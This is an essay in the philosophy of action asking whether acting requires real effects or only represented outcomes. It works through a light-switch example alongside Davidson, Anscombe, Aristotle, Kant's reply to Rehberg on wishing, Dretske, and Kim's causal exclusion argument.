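# Whether Action Must Have Real Effects or Can Work Through Represented and Imagined Outcomes

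## The question and the terms it needs

An action is something an agent does, not something that merely happens to it. Getting out of bed is usually an action, while falling out of bed usually isn't. Philosophers who study the difference have mostly looked at things people do on purpose. In these cases, the agent has in mind an outcome that does not yet exist. The outcome often comes about a moment later, but sometimes it never does, and the agent still seems to have done something.

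How much of what an agent has in mind must be real, or become real, for her to have acted? On one view, an action must change something, and if nothing changes, the agent has only thought. On another, it is enough that the agent is moved by a represented outcome. A represented outcome is a state of affairs as the agent thinks of it, whether or not it is ever real.

### One switch, five times

A woman comes into a dark room, wants light, and flips the switch by the door. Here are five versions of what happens.

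1. The light comes on.
2. The bulb is dead. The switch moves and the room stays dark.
3. She is paralysed without knowing it. She sets out to flip the switch and takes herself to have done it, but her arm has not moved.
4. She is dreaming. In the dream the light comes on, while her body lies still in bed.
5. She is wearing a headset, and knows it. She moves her hand, and a virtual lamp lights up a virtual room.

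In an old example from *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes an agent who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. On his view, the agent has done one thing that can be described in four ways. Some of the descriptions mention only what the hand did, while others include a result.

The woman who flipped the switch did not turn on the light, because the bulb was dead, but she certainly acted. By Davidson's test, a person is the agent of an event if she did it intentionally under at least one description, and "flipping the switch" is one. Failures generally pass this test, since someone who misreads a sign is still reading it and someone who miscalculates is still calculating. Davidson concludes, in a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, that "we never do more than move our bodies: the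 rest is up to nature". If that is right, the woman's own contribution may be exactly the same whether the bulb is good or dead.

An action can have a point in two senses: the agent can have a purpose in doing it, and it can achieve that purpose. When someone flips a light switch and the bulb is dead, her action has a point only in the first sense, but anyone who knows her purpose can understand what she did. Davidson holds that a belief explains an action whether the belief is true or false, and that from the agent's side there was something to be said for the action when she acted. She would also have had a purpose in this sense if she had been paralyzed.

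It is harder to say whether the paralysed woman *acted*. Davidson takes the most basic actions to be bodily movements, though he counts standing fast, deciding and computing as movements. She decided, so perhaps she acted at least in deciding. Some philosophers would add that she tried, and that trying is itself an action. The dreamer's case is even more doubtful, since she may only have dreamed that she decided.

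In the virtual room she clearly did something, because her hand moved and a computer changed state. Whether she succeeded depends on what she wanted. She succeeded if she wanted the virtual room lit so that she could get on with the game, but not if she had forgotten she was wearing the headset and wanted to read the newspaper on her lap.

### Belief, desire, intention and what they are about

A *belief* is the state of taking something to be so, as when the woman believes that the switch works the light. A *desire* is harder to define. According to the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so, and displeasure in its seeming not to be. The two theories could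 imply different desires in the virtual room, where a great deal seems to be so. The first theory also has trouble with desires that no action could serve, such as the desire never to have been born. Its defenders may reply that these are only *wishes*. A wish, here, is a desire for an outcome that the agent does not expect to be able to bring about.

*Intention* is the state of being settled on doing something, and it guides the doing. Desire alone doesn't settle what a person will do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, a person wants equally to spend a holiday in Poughkeepsie or in Daytona Beach, and she goes on deliberating until she forms an intention to go to one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. For example, a woman may intend to change a bulb tomorrow, flip a switch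 with the intention of lighting the room, or flip the switch intentionally. Philosophers disagree about which of the three explains the others.

All these states have *content*, which is what they represent, as distinct from the physical state that carries it. The content of the woman's desire is that the room be lit. The carrier is presumably some condition of her brain, and it exists whether or not the room is ever lit. Davidson points out that "I turned on the light" reports a particular event, with every detail fixed, while "I wanted to turn on the light" does not pick out that event in advance, since any of an indefinitely large number of ways of turning on the light would have satisfied the desire. Neither sentence entails the other. So a desire that is never fulfilled is still complete, with the same content it would have had if it had been fulfilled.

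Belief and desire differ in their *direction of fit*. *Direction of Fit* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, gives the usual formula, which is mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires. If the woman believes that the bulb works and it is dead, her belief is wrong and she ought to change it. If she wants light and the room is dark, she has made no mistake, and the room needs to change. Intention resembles desire in this respect.

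A *success condition* is what has to be the case for a desire to be satisfied or an intention carried out. A desire and an intention can have different success conditions even when they seem to concern the same thing. Suppose the prowler, groping along the wall, turns on the light before the woman can. Her desire that the room be lit is satisfied, but her intention to turn on the light herself is not carried out. An intention can also be fulfilled without an intentional action. On the Stanford entry's account of intention, someone who intends to skip breakfast and then forgets about breakfast has done what he intended, but not intentionally.

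### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Does action need a real effect?" sounds like one question, and the five versions show that it is at least four.

- **Outcome:** must the outcome aimed at come about?
- **Cause:** must the agent's representation of the outcome cause anything?
- **Effect:** must there be an effect outside the agent's mind?
- **Belief:** must the agent believe that there will be one?

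| Version | Does the outcome come about? | Does her thought of it cause anything? | Does anything change outside her mind? | Does she expect a change there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | Yes | Yes, on the usual view | Yes | Yes |
| Dead bulb | No | Yes, on the usual view | Yes, the switch moves | Yes |
| Paralysed | No | Perhaps an attempt | Not in the room | Yes |
| Dreaming | Only in the dream | Perhaps more of the dream | Not in the room | So it seems to her |
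| Virtual room | A virtual lamp lights up | Yes, on the usual view | Yes, hand and computer | Yes, but no real lamp |

With a dead bulb, a person can flip the switch but cannot turn on the light, so only the second description requires the light to come on. The progressive form complicates this because it can describe an action that is never completed. A person can be crossing the road and never have crossed it, because a car hits her the moment she steps off the kerb. Similarly, someone can be lighting a room without ever getting it lit. It is less clear whether the progressive still applies when success was impossible from the start. The entry on intention has a parallel case in a man who means to walk home by the shortest route and has already taken a wrong turn. Either he is not walking home by the shortest route, or he is in the middle of doing something that he can no longer do.

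For the cause question, suppose the woman is reaching for the switch when someone bumps into her and her hand knocks it down. The light comes on, as she wanted, but turning it on wasn't her action, just as spilling coffee isn't a man's action when somebody jiggles his arm. So it isn't enough that what happened matches what she wanted. It seems that it must also happen because she wanted it. Davidson points out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. He takes the "because" to be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also describes non-causal theories, on which an agent's goal makes sense of what she does without being a state that produces it, and reports that most philosophers reject them.

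The dead bulb shows that the effect question differs from the outcome question, since the switch moved but the light didn't come on. Isolating the effect question requires a case in which nothing is supposed to happen outside the mind. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, asks whether running through a tune in one's head is an action, but sets the matter aside as a subtlety his definition doesn't allow for. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, is more willing to say yes. People reason, direct their attention and form intentions, apparently on purpose, and others may hold them responsible for doing so. If these are actions, the answer to the effect question is no, whatever one concludes about paralysis and dreams.

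None of the five versions tests the belief question, because in all of them the woman expects, or seems to expect, that something will happen. In a better case from Davidson, a man writes heavily on a stack of paper, hoping to make ten carbon copies but not confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is intentionally making ten copies. The entry on intention describes someone recovering from paralysis who tries, under anaesthetic and with his hand behind his back, to clench his fist. He clenches it but does not believe that he has, which reverses the case of the paralysed woman, who is sure of a movement that never took place. Cognitivists reject what such cases suggest, because they hold that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. They can reply that the man only intends to try. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues for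 a middle position, on which the belief always accompanies the intention but is not part of it.

### Six ways of not being real

People who say that an outcome is "only represented" or "not real" may mean different things. The lit room is *not yet real* while the woman's hand is on its way to the switch. The same is true of anything an agent sets out to bring about, including what she does bring about, so it hardly counts against the reality of her action. With the dead bulb, the lit room is *never realised*. When she reaches out, her state may be the same in both cases, and only what happens afterwards has to differ. The paralysed woman also *believes in error* that her arm has moved. Her mistake is about the present, and she could in principle discover it by looking.

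If the woman stands in the doorway and pictures the room lit while knowing that it is dark, the lit room is *imagined* and she has made no mistake. A *dreamed* light is like an imagined one in that no lamp is burning, but it resembles an erroneous belief in that the dreamer usually doesn't regard it as imaginary. A *simulated* light differs from both because it corresponds to something real. A computer is running, a display is glowing, and other people with headsets may see the same lamp and find it still on after she has left. An argument that acting accomplishes nothing in a dream may therefore not apply to a simulation, and what is true of a failed action may not be true of an imagined one.

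### Two places to start

Much of the disagreement about the five versions comes from two ideas of what action is. On one, stated by Hyman, to act is "to bring about or cause some kind of change", and the agent is whatever brings the change about. Wasps act when they build a nest, and so does the sun when it melts butter. Hyman calls it "absurdly provincial" to confine agency to human beings. On this conception, the woman acts even when the bulb is dead, because she changes the position of the switch, and she also acts in the virtual room. The paralysed woman does nothing to the switch or to her arm, so if she acts at all, the change must occur somewhere further inside her.

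The other idea is that to act is to be moved by one's own reasons or intentions. Something a person does unintentionally, such as alerting a prowler, counts as her action only because it is also, or stems from, something she did intentionally. The entry on agency calls this the standard conception. It excludes the sun from the class of agents, as most people would want. It also makes the paralysed woman's case harder to decide, because she has both the reasons and the intention.

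Both ideas have difficult cases. Ferrero objects that "causing change" is too broad, since it includes vinegar curdling milk, while a stress on producing changes seems to leave out deliberate refraining and the times when an agent merely watches over events that are already going her way. Hyman accepts an exclusion of this kind. He does not count holding one's breath as an action, because it prevents a change. The standard conception has trouble with simpler kinds of action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of them. The two ideas are compatible. One can hold, as Davidson does, that the agent's reasons make a movement an action and that the movement's effects supply further descriptions of what she did.

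Together, the two ideas allow for an agent who has sound reasons for acting but whose outcomes exist only in her own representations. One objection to the suggestion that such an agent could carry on as before is that acting would have no point if its outcomes were only represented and never real. This may be called the *pointlessness objection*. The philosophers who raised it were asking what follows if the world is only representation, so they could not treat the dreaming woman as a special case.

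## How the thought of an outcome can move an agent

The woman in the dark room reaches for the switch because she wants the room lit. That explains her movement even if the bulb is dead and the room stays dark. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks that explaining an action means giving its cause. The lit room cannot be the cause, because a cause has to exist in time to produce its effect, and the room is not yet lit when she reaches.

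Philosophers who hold a non-causal theory of action do not face this puzzle. Most others say that the woman's thought of the lit room, rather than the lit room itself, causes her arm to move. She has that thought in time for it to cause the movement, whether or not the bulb lights. But it is not obvious how a thought could move an arm, or whether the content of the thought would make any difference to the movement.

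### Aristotle on imagination and movement

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle argues that desire makes an animal move from place to place. Thinking does not seem to be enough, because the mind can dwell on something terrifying without commanding fear, and a person who knows medicine may not be healing anyone. He argues that thought never moves an animal that wants nothing. People who resist a temptation seem to show that desire is not enough either, since they have the desire and do not act on it, but Aristotle replies that the reasoned wish that defeats the temptation is also a desire.

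Desire is always for something, and Aristotle holds that this object starts the animal's movement without itself moving, "by being apprehended in thought or imagination". The desire, which is itself a kind of movement in the animal, then moves the animal. The object need not push or touch anything, because the animal only has to think of it or imagine it, and can do so before the object exists.

Scholars disagree about what the first mover is. If it is the thing desired, Aristotle's account works for a thirsty animal at a pool but not for a man who wants a coat that does not exist yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) takes the first mover to be the mental act of perceiving, imagining or thinking of the thing. This reading fits Aristotle's requirement that the animal apprehend the object, and it explains how an animal can be moved by something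 that does not exist yet. Even the animal at the pool is after something that does not exist yet, namely its having drunk.

The coat example comes from Aristotle's *On the Motion of Animals*. A man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, but a coat requires something else first, which requires another thing in turn. He reasons back until he reaches something he can get at once, and starts there. The thought of the coat guides every step he takes, even if the cloth runs out and he never finishes it.

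Aristotle also offers a physical mechanism. Perceiving or imagining something heats or chills the region around the heart, which makes parts of the body swell or shrink. A tiny change at the centre produces a large one in the limbs, and he compares this to a small shift of the rudder swinging a ship's prow. He also compares animals to automatic puppets, in which releasing a few levers sets everything moving. Imagination can start this process because the form of a hot or frightening thing in the mind is somewhat like the thing itself, which is why "we shudder and are frightened at a mere idea". Later in *Motion of Animals*, he says that imagination prepares desire, desire prepares the bodily affections, and these prepare the limbs. This happens so quickly that thinking one ought to go and going are almost simultaneous, unless something gets in the way.

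Aristotle does not always give imagination so much power. In another passage of his work on the soul (*On the Vital Principle* in an older translation), he writes that someone who believes in a terrible event reacts at once as if it were real, while someone who merely imagines it is like a spectator looking at a picture. The two passages may be compatible, since he also says that the heart can move when the mind has not commanded fear. An idea might be enough to make someone shudder but not always enough to make them flee. He cannot mean that flight always requires belief, because he thinks that other animals, which also flee, have imagination but no beliefs.

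Aristotle sets two conditions on what can move an animal to act. It must be good, or at least appear good, so a man who mistakes poison for water will reach for it just as readily. It must also be something that action can bring about. The woman with the dead bulb cannot produce light by using the switch, so either Aristotle means that the outcome has to *seem* achievable, or his account does not cover her. The first reading is more attractive because she reaches for the switch exactly as she would if the bulb worked, although Aristotle does not say so explicitly. It also implies that someone who thinks an outcome is out of reach will not act to get it. They can still want it, however, and this kind of wanting posed a problem for Kant.

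### Kant's definition and Rehberg's objection

Immanuel Kant defined the faculty of desire as the power to be, through one's representations, the cause of the reality of their objects. When a person sees a lamp, the lamp comes first and the representation follows. When a person desires a lit room, the representation comes first and, by moving her hand, causes the room to be lit. The outcome can come late or not at all, because her representation of it is what moves her to act.

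August Wilhelm Rehberg was a civil servant in Hanover who, according to *August Wilhelm Rehberg* (Walschots 2025), also made several important contributions to the philosophy of his time. He reviewed Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* in 1788, and *Dutifully Wishing* (Englert 2017) sets out his objection. Wishing is a form of desire, but a wish cannot make its object real. Suppose the woman knows there is a power cut. She doesn't bother with the switch, but she still wishes the room were lit, and her wish doesn't light it. If Kant's definition holds for every desire, her wish is not a desire. It plainly is one, so the definition looks false.

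Kant answered in two versions of a footnote to the *Critique of the Power of Judgement*. In the version of about 1789, he grants that wishes are desires that cannot produce their objects, but says this proves only that the faculty of desire sometimes contradicts itself. Such cases may interest empirical psychologists, but they do not affect the definition, which describes desire as it works before anything deflects it. Logicians, similarly, need not concern themselves with how prejudice spoils people's reasoning.

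Kant warns that novels and mystical tales of superhuman perfection feed empty desires, which overexcite and weaken the heart and use up people's powers for nothing. But he sees one benefit in wishing, which is that it lets people set out to get something before they know whether they can, and they usually discover what they can do only by trying.

Kant dropped the footnote before the book came out in 1790. By October 1792 he had sent his publisher a new version for the second edition, which he called the only important correction. It begins almost word for word like the old one, but Kant now writes that wishes cannot produce their objects "by their means alone". He places the contradiction in the person, who works towards an object through his representation alone while expecting no success, rather than in the faculty. He no longer dismisses the matter as one for psychologists, and he omits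 the warning about novels. He claims that every wish, however fantastic, contains a representation of its own causality, and that this is easiest to see in longing. He thinks even prayers for naturally impossible things prove that representations are related to their objects as causes. He now regards the illusion in empty wishes as the result of a beneficent arrangement of human nature.

In 1789 Kant saved his definition by setting wishes aside, but in 1793 he treats them as proper cases of desire and so has to require less of desire. A desire can represent itself as causing its object without actually causing it. A widow who longs for her husband's return wants it *as if* her longing could bring him back, though she knows it can't. Kant therefore concedes to Rehberg that a desire can be complete without producing its object. He could still keep the wording of the definition, because it describes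 a power, and a power can fail. Someone who can lift weights still has that power when she meets one too heavy for her. His appeal to prayer is less convincing, because prayers show that wishes make people kneel and speak, but not that wishes tend to produce the things people wish for.

Englert interprets Kant's two footnotes as showing that Kant came to see wishing as efficacious and even morally important. He emphasizes the phrase "by their means alone", which he thinks leaves open that a wish might come true with help from elsewhere. This reading fits some wishes, but in the same footnote Kant also mentions naturally impossible ends, which no ordinary help could secure. And in 1789 Kant already thought that wishes had effects, though harmful ones, because they wore out the heart.

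Englert acknowledges that his explanation of the change is partly conjecture. Between the two editions, Kant was working on *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, where he says that the human race has a shared duty to work towards a moral community that no individual can bring about. Englert suggests that individuals then needed a way to desire something beyond their own power. He finds it in what Kant calls the spirit of prayer, a standing wish to be worthy of the Kingdom of God. If this wish is earnest, it brings about its own object, because the object is the wisher's own character. It would be a rare case of a desire that makes its object real without any outward act. Even an earnest wish for light, by contrast, does not light a room. Englert compares idle wishing to pressing the accelerator of a car that is up on blocks with no wheels.

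### Whether it matters what a thought is about

Aristotle and Kant assume that a thought moves an agent because of what it represents. More recent philosophers accept that the brain state carrying the woman's desire can move her arm, but question whether the desire's content plays any part. When a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, the sound breaks it, and the glass would have broken just the same if her words had meant something else or nothing. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes this example from Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

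Perhaps the woman's brain state moves her arm, but the fact that it represents a lit room plays no part, just as the meaning of a singer's words plays no part when her voice breaks a glass. Davidson's claim that reasons are causes would not rule this out, because the singing is a cause too. Dretske wrote that if beliefs and desires were not causally relevant to behaviour, he failed to see why they would be worth having.

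Dretske's own answer, as *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) explains it, begins by distinguishing an arm's rising from a person's raising it. The rising is a movement, while the raising, for Dretske, is a process in which some inner state causes the movement. One can ask for two kinds of cause of such a process. For example, when a thermostat turns on the heater because the temperature has fallen below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The same fall would have turned on the washing machine if somebody had connected the thermostat to that instead. The installer's connecting it to the heater is the *structuring cause*, which explains why cold makes this thermostat turn on a heater and not something else. Dretske holds that people who ask for an agent's reasons are always asking for a structuring cause.

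In an animal, learning takes the place of the installer. Suppose a rat has an inner state that occurs only when there is a bar in front of it. The state *indicates* the bar, in the strict sense that, given the state and certain fixed background conditions, the probability of a bar is one. If pressing the bar brings food, the state gradually comes to cause pressing because it indicates the bar. Dretske says that the state has then acquired the *function* of indicating the bar. Things with functions can malfunction, so the state can now occur when there is no bar, in which case the rat misrepresents its surroundings. On his account, the rat's desire is its tendency to form such connections when the result is food. No such learning connects the soprano's words to the glass.

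Dretske's theory would answer the opening puzzle by explaining the rat's bar-pressing through the food it got earlier, not the food it is about to get. If he is right, an agent needs some real outcomes in its past as well as a representation.

Ludwig finds this implausible. If a man who came into existence five minutes ago opened a window, it would be natural to explain this by his desire for fresh air, although he has no learning history. A defender of Dretske could reply that such a man has no beliefs or desires yet, so this objection may not settle much. Ludwig's better objection is that no belief has its own type of behaviour. A timid man who believes that someone has insulted him may do nothing, while an angry man may hit the offender or plot his downfall. Learning can hardly have attached the belief to one type of movement, and it is hard to see how learning could explain the new things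 people do because of what they believe.

Another objection is that, on Dretske's account, a state gets its content by coming to control a movement. It already controls the movement by the time it has the content, so the content comes too late to explain why, much as the lit room did. The state controls the movement because it *used to* indicate the bar. One could answer that the content at least points to this history, but then, Ludwig asks, why not simply mention the history?

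Content also seems to depend partly on the thinker's surroundings, as many philosophers hold. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* uses the example of someone who believes that the water in a bucket is frozen and puts the bucket over a fire. She presumably wouldn't have done so if she had believed it was steaming hot. On a planet with a different liquid that seemed just like water, a physically identical thinker would have a belief about that liquid, but she would put her bucket over the fire with exactly the same movements. Some differences in content therefore seem to make no difference to what a body does. But the difference between frozen and steaming clearly matters. Nobody could replace one of those beliefs with the other without changing the brain, whereas a soprano can change her words without changing the note.

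### Kim's exclusion argument

Even if every such difference in content comes with a difference in the brain, the brain alone might cause the action. Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into an argument against *nonreductive physicalism*, the view that physical events determine all mental events but are distinct from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets out the argument's principles. The argument applies to the woman at the switch as follows.

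1. Her desire for light causes her hand to move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Her hand's moving is a physical event, so activity in her nerves and muscles is sufficient to cause it.
3. Her desire is distinct from this physical activity.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, it has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent causes converge on it, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning both set fire to one house.
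5. Her desire and the physical activity are not independent, because the desire depends on what happens in her brain.
6. So they do not both cause the movement. By step 2 the physical activity does, and therefore the desire does not, which contradicts step 1.

Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes Kim as writing that the problem "arises from the very notion of causal explanation" and needs no heavy metaphysics. Step 4 is a partial exception. One argument for it is that if desires were additional causes, every deliberate movement would be a coincidence like the doubly lit fire, and such coincidences would happen constantly. But two things don't occur together by coincidence when one determines the other. A better argument is that a sufficient cause leaves nothing for a second cause to add. This assumes that causes produce their effects by something like a push, which many of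 Kim's critics deny.

Each of the first three steps has its opponents too. *Epiphenomenalists* reject step 1 and accept that desires accompany movements without causing them. Dualists who reject step 2 let the mind intervene in the physical world, which conflicts with the conservation laws of physics and with what neuroscientists have found out about the causes of behaviour. Reductionists reject step 3 and say that the desire *is* the brain activity, so there is only one cause. They have difficulty explaining how humans and sharks can both be hungry for fish when different things are going on in their brains.

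Davidson's position is close to reductionism. He holds that a single event has both a mental and a physical description, and that its effects don't depend on how anyone describes it. Critics reply with cases like that of a heavy green pear, which tips a scale because it is heavy, not because it is green. Likewise, the woman's brain event may move her hand because of its physical properties, and the fact that it is a desire for light may be irrelevant. This is the same problem as the soprano's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes as the question of how something mental could cause what it does *as* mental.

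Replies that change the account of causation do better on this point. In one such reply, a cause is whatever makes the difference to its effect. If the woman had not wanted light, her hand would have stayed by her side. If she had wanted light but a slightly different pattern of neurons had carried the desire, her hand would still have gone to the switch. So the desire, rather than the exact pattern of neurons, made the difference. Critics object that this breaks step 2, since the physical event no longer counts as a cause. Some defenders welcome this result and say that mental causes sometimes exclude physical ones.

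A related account tests for causes by intervention. If someone who believes carrots are healthy is made to believe they are poisonous, she will stop eating them. A strict test would require changing the belief while holding the brain fixed, which nobody can do. James Woodward, who developed the account, answers that a test should not require the impossible. Kim objected more generally that an effect can depend on something that does nothing to bring it about. If a knife had cast no shadow, there would have been no wound, but the shadow did not cause the wound. The comparison with desires is imperfect, because a surgeon can remove the shadow by moving the lamp and still make the cut, while no one can remove the woman's desire without also changing what produces her movement.

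### What exists when she reaches

None of these positions gives the lit room itself any part in moving her hand. Reductionists say a brain state moves it, dualists say a state of mind does, and epiphenomenalists say it is whatever carries the desire, since they think the desire itself has no effect. Dretske also requires real outcomes, but only earlier ones. Whether content is a cause or only accompanies one remains open, but the answer doesn't affect what has to be real at this stage. The woman must really represent the room as lit, even if it never is. The paralysed woman meets this condition as fully as the woman whose light comes on.

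Being moved by a representation is not enough for action, however. A man who shudders at the thought of a snake moves because of something he represents, even if there is no snake nearby. The shudder and its cause are both real, but he hasn't acted.

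## What intention and trying require of the world

Reaching for a switch is an action, but shuddering is not. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. Hornsby (1980) observes in *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* that a person's arm must have risen if she raised it, but it can rise without her raising it, so something else may have to be true for her to have raised it.

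Davidson looked for the missing condition in the causes of the movement, and Elizabeth Anscombe in what the agent knows. Other philosophers have looked to trying, which seems to occur even when the arm stays down. These proposals differ greatly in what they require of the world outside the agent's mind.

### Reasons that are also causes

According to Davidson, anyone who acts for a reason has a pair of attitudes, which he calls the *primary reason*. One is an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind, such as wanting to do them or thinking them a duty. The other is a belief that the action is of that kind. The woman wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do so. The pair *rationalises* her action, in the sense that it shows what she saw in it. Davidson also claims that the pair causes her hand to move.

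An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action shows why Davidson wanted both. Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a bottle of cream soda and thinks he could get one at Gus's, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire would make sense of the trip. For Davidson, the difference is that only the desire for a haircut caused it. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have to explain the difference another way, and some appeal to what Larry would have done in other circumstances. He would have stayed at home if Gus had given up cutting hair, and he would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda. A causal theorist will ask what makes these claims true, if not causes.

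A. I. Melden objected that desires and intentions are too closely tied to actions to cause them. A driver who raises his arm is signalling only if he intends to signal, so that intention does not seem to be a separate cause of the signalling. But a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and the sun and the burn are still separate things. Describing an effect in terms of its cause does not make the two any less distinct.

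Davidson holds that one action can have many descriptions. In his example, a queen kills a king by moving her hand and emptying a vial of poison into his ear. The description of what she did can be stretched like an accordion to include the death, or squeezed to mention only her hand, but the action stays the same. This is his argument for the remark that "we never do more than move our bodies". He later added a note that the remark misleads out of context, because moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body, and he had argued that it is not.

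So Davidson requires very little beyond the body, but he does require the body to move. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, finds this an odd place to draw the line. He imagines a patient whose physiotherapist asks him to move his arm after an accident. The patient finds that he can't, just as he might find that he can't lift a heavy weight. His arm is part of nature, and it doesn't move when he tries to move it. McGinn asks whether it would be more accurate to say that people never do more than try. This is a fair question if Davidson leaves out the light because the bulb might fail, since the arm might fail too.

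### The climber and the wild pigs

Davidson knew that an event can have the right causes without being an action. He describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They would rationalise letting go, and they cause his grip to slacken, but he does not let go intentionally.

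In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man acted, since he fired the gun on purpose, and his action caused the death he wanted, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally.

Philosophers call causal routes like these *deviant*. The climber's route goes wrong inside him, before he has done anything, while the gunman's goes wrong between his action and its result. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

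Several philosophers have tried to specify how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to be an intentional action. Alfred Mele proposes that the intention must be the *proximate* cause, with nothing in between. This excludes Davidson's climber, who never formed an intention to let go, and would also exclude a climber who formed one and was so appalled by it that his hands shook. But nerves and muscles always come between an intention and a movement, so a defender has to explain why trembling counts as an interruption when a nerve signal does not.

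A more popular proposal is that the movement must respond to circumstances as deliberate movements do. The climber's movement fails this test. He would have opened his hands the same way if the rope had been stickier, and he would not have adjusted if he had noticed a safety latch holding the rope to his hips, because he was not acting. Harry Frankfurt argued that philosophers were wrong to look for what makes a movement an action in the events before it. He held that the agent must guide the movement while it is happening, and that earlier events cannot supply this guidance. In Kieran Setiya's version, the agent's desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object".

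If action requires an agent to guide her bodily movement, the movement must be real, but the intended outcome need not come about. The woman with the dead bulb meets this requirement, because her hand would have gone a little further to the left if the switch had been there. The woman in the headset also guides her hand, although she does so using a picture of a lamp. The paralysed woman has an intention but no movement for it to guide, so on such a theory she does not act, however complete her reasons are.

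Mele and Paul Moser suggest that an agent brings about a result intentionally only if events roughly follow his plan. The gunman planned to kill his victim with a bullet, and pigs were not part of that plan. The word "roughly" is needed because no plan covers every detail, but it leaves room for dispute. If the bullet had killed the victim after bouncing off a rock, some people would say that the plan had worked and others that the gunman had been lucky.

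Philosophers have not agreed on any of these repairs. Some think problems will keep arising because they come from trying to build actions out of bodily movements and mental causes. These philosophers tend to prefer Anscombe's approach, although critics have argued that it has similar problems.

### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man moving his arm up and down. When asked why, he says he is operating a pump. When asked again, he says he is pumping water, then that he is poisoning the people in the house, whose supply he knows is contaminated, and finally that he wants to kill them to bring about world peace. His answers run from means to end and give the descriptions under which his action is intentional. If he had replied "I was not aware I was doing that" when asked why he was pumping water, he would not have been pumping it intentionally.

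Anscombe therefore thinks that an agent has to know what she is doing, and that this knowledge differs from the knowledge a bystander could have. A student has to look at the board to find out what the teacher is writing, but the teacher knows without looking. An encyclopedia entry on the book retells Anscombe's best-known comparison, in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective follows him, writing down whatever goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects his list. If the shopper's list doesn't match, he has picked up the wrong thing and ought to change what is in the basket. Anscombe says that in such a case "the mistake is in the performance", a phrase she borrows from an ancient work in the Aristotelian tradition.

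This is the difference in direction of fit between belief and desire, but Anscombe applies it to a kind of knowledge, which she calls *practical knowledge*. She takes her description of it from Thomas Aquinas, who said that it is "the cause of what it understands". Ordinary knowledge comes from the things a person knows about, whereas practical knowledge is at least their *formal* cause, which in Aristotle's vocabulary means that it makes them the kind of thing they are. The man's arm goes up and down in any case, but his understanding of what he is doing makes the movement a case of poisoning a household on purpose. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe also thought that practical knowledge produces the movement, as reasons do on Davidson's account.

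Ozaltun, in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, argues that an agent's practical knowledge is knowledge of what actually happens. On this reading, the paralysed woman does not know that she is flipping the switch, because nobody is flipping it. Ozaltun rejects the way many readers have understood one passage of *Intention*, which is roughly that an agent could have practical knowledge whatever happened in the world. This may seem to follow if her thought makes her action what it is. The paralysed woman would then know that she was flipping the switch, and the motionless switch would be a mistake in her performance. Ozaltun's view fits Anscombe's slogan "I do what happens", which *What am I and What am I doing?* connects with her argument that the word "I" does not refer to anything.

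So Anscombe's account requires more of the world than Davidson's. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) reproduces a passage that develops this contrast. According to the passage, walking, eating and writing are ways of moving that extend beyond the body, rather than bodily movements that then have effects elsewhere. People can walk or run only on a surface, "in a world outside ourselves that also acts on us". If that is right, someone who runs in a dream isn't running at all, because there is no ground under her feet.

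### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's counterexample to Anscombe is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies. If the pressure reaches the bottom sheet, he is making ten copies intentionally, even though he doesn't know or confidently believe that he is.

Anscombe's defenders reply that the story could describe two situations. The man may be able to check his work, find that he has made only five copies, and make another five. In that case he can know that he is making ten copies, because "he is making ten copies" does not imply that he will have made ten after one pass of the pen. Or he may have only one chance, as in a copy-making tournament. Then he doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but they say that his making ten would be too accidental to be intentional, just as the death by stampede was too accidental to be an intentional killing.

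The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second half seems to treat doubt as luck. An experienced clerk may have a good sense of how hard to press and still be unable to see the tenth sheet. If that sheet comes out legible, it is because he pressed as he meant to.

John Schwenkler gives a case that avoids the question of luck. In his version, Anscombe's poisoner is filling one of several cisterns, and he knows that some are broken but not which. His happens to be sound, so the water is rising in it. He is in full control of the pump, and it is no accident that his pumping fills the cistern. Yet he can honestly say only that he *thinks* he is filling it, since he would think the same at a broken one.

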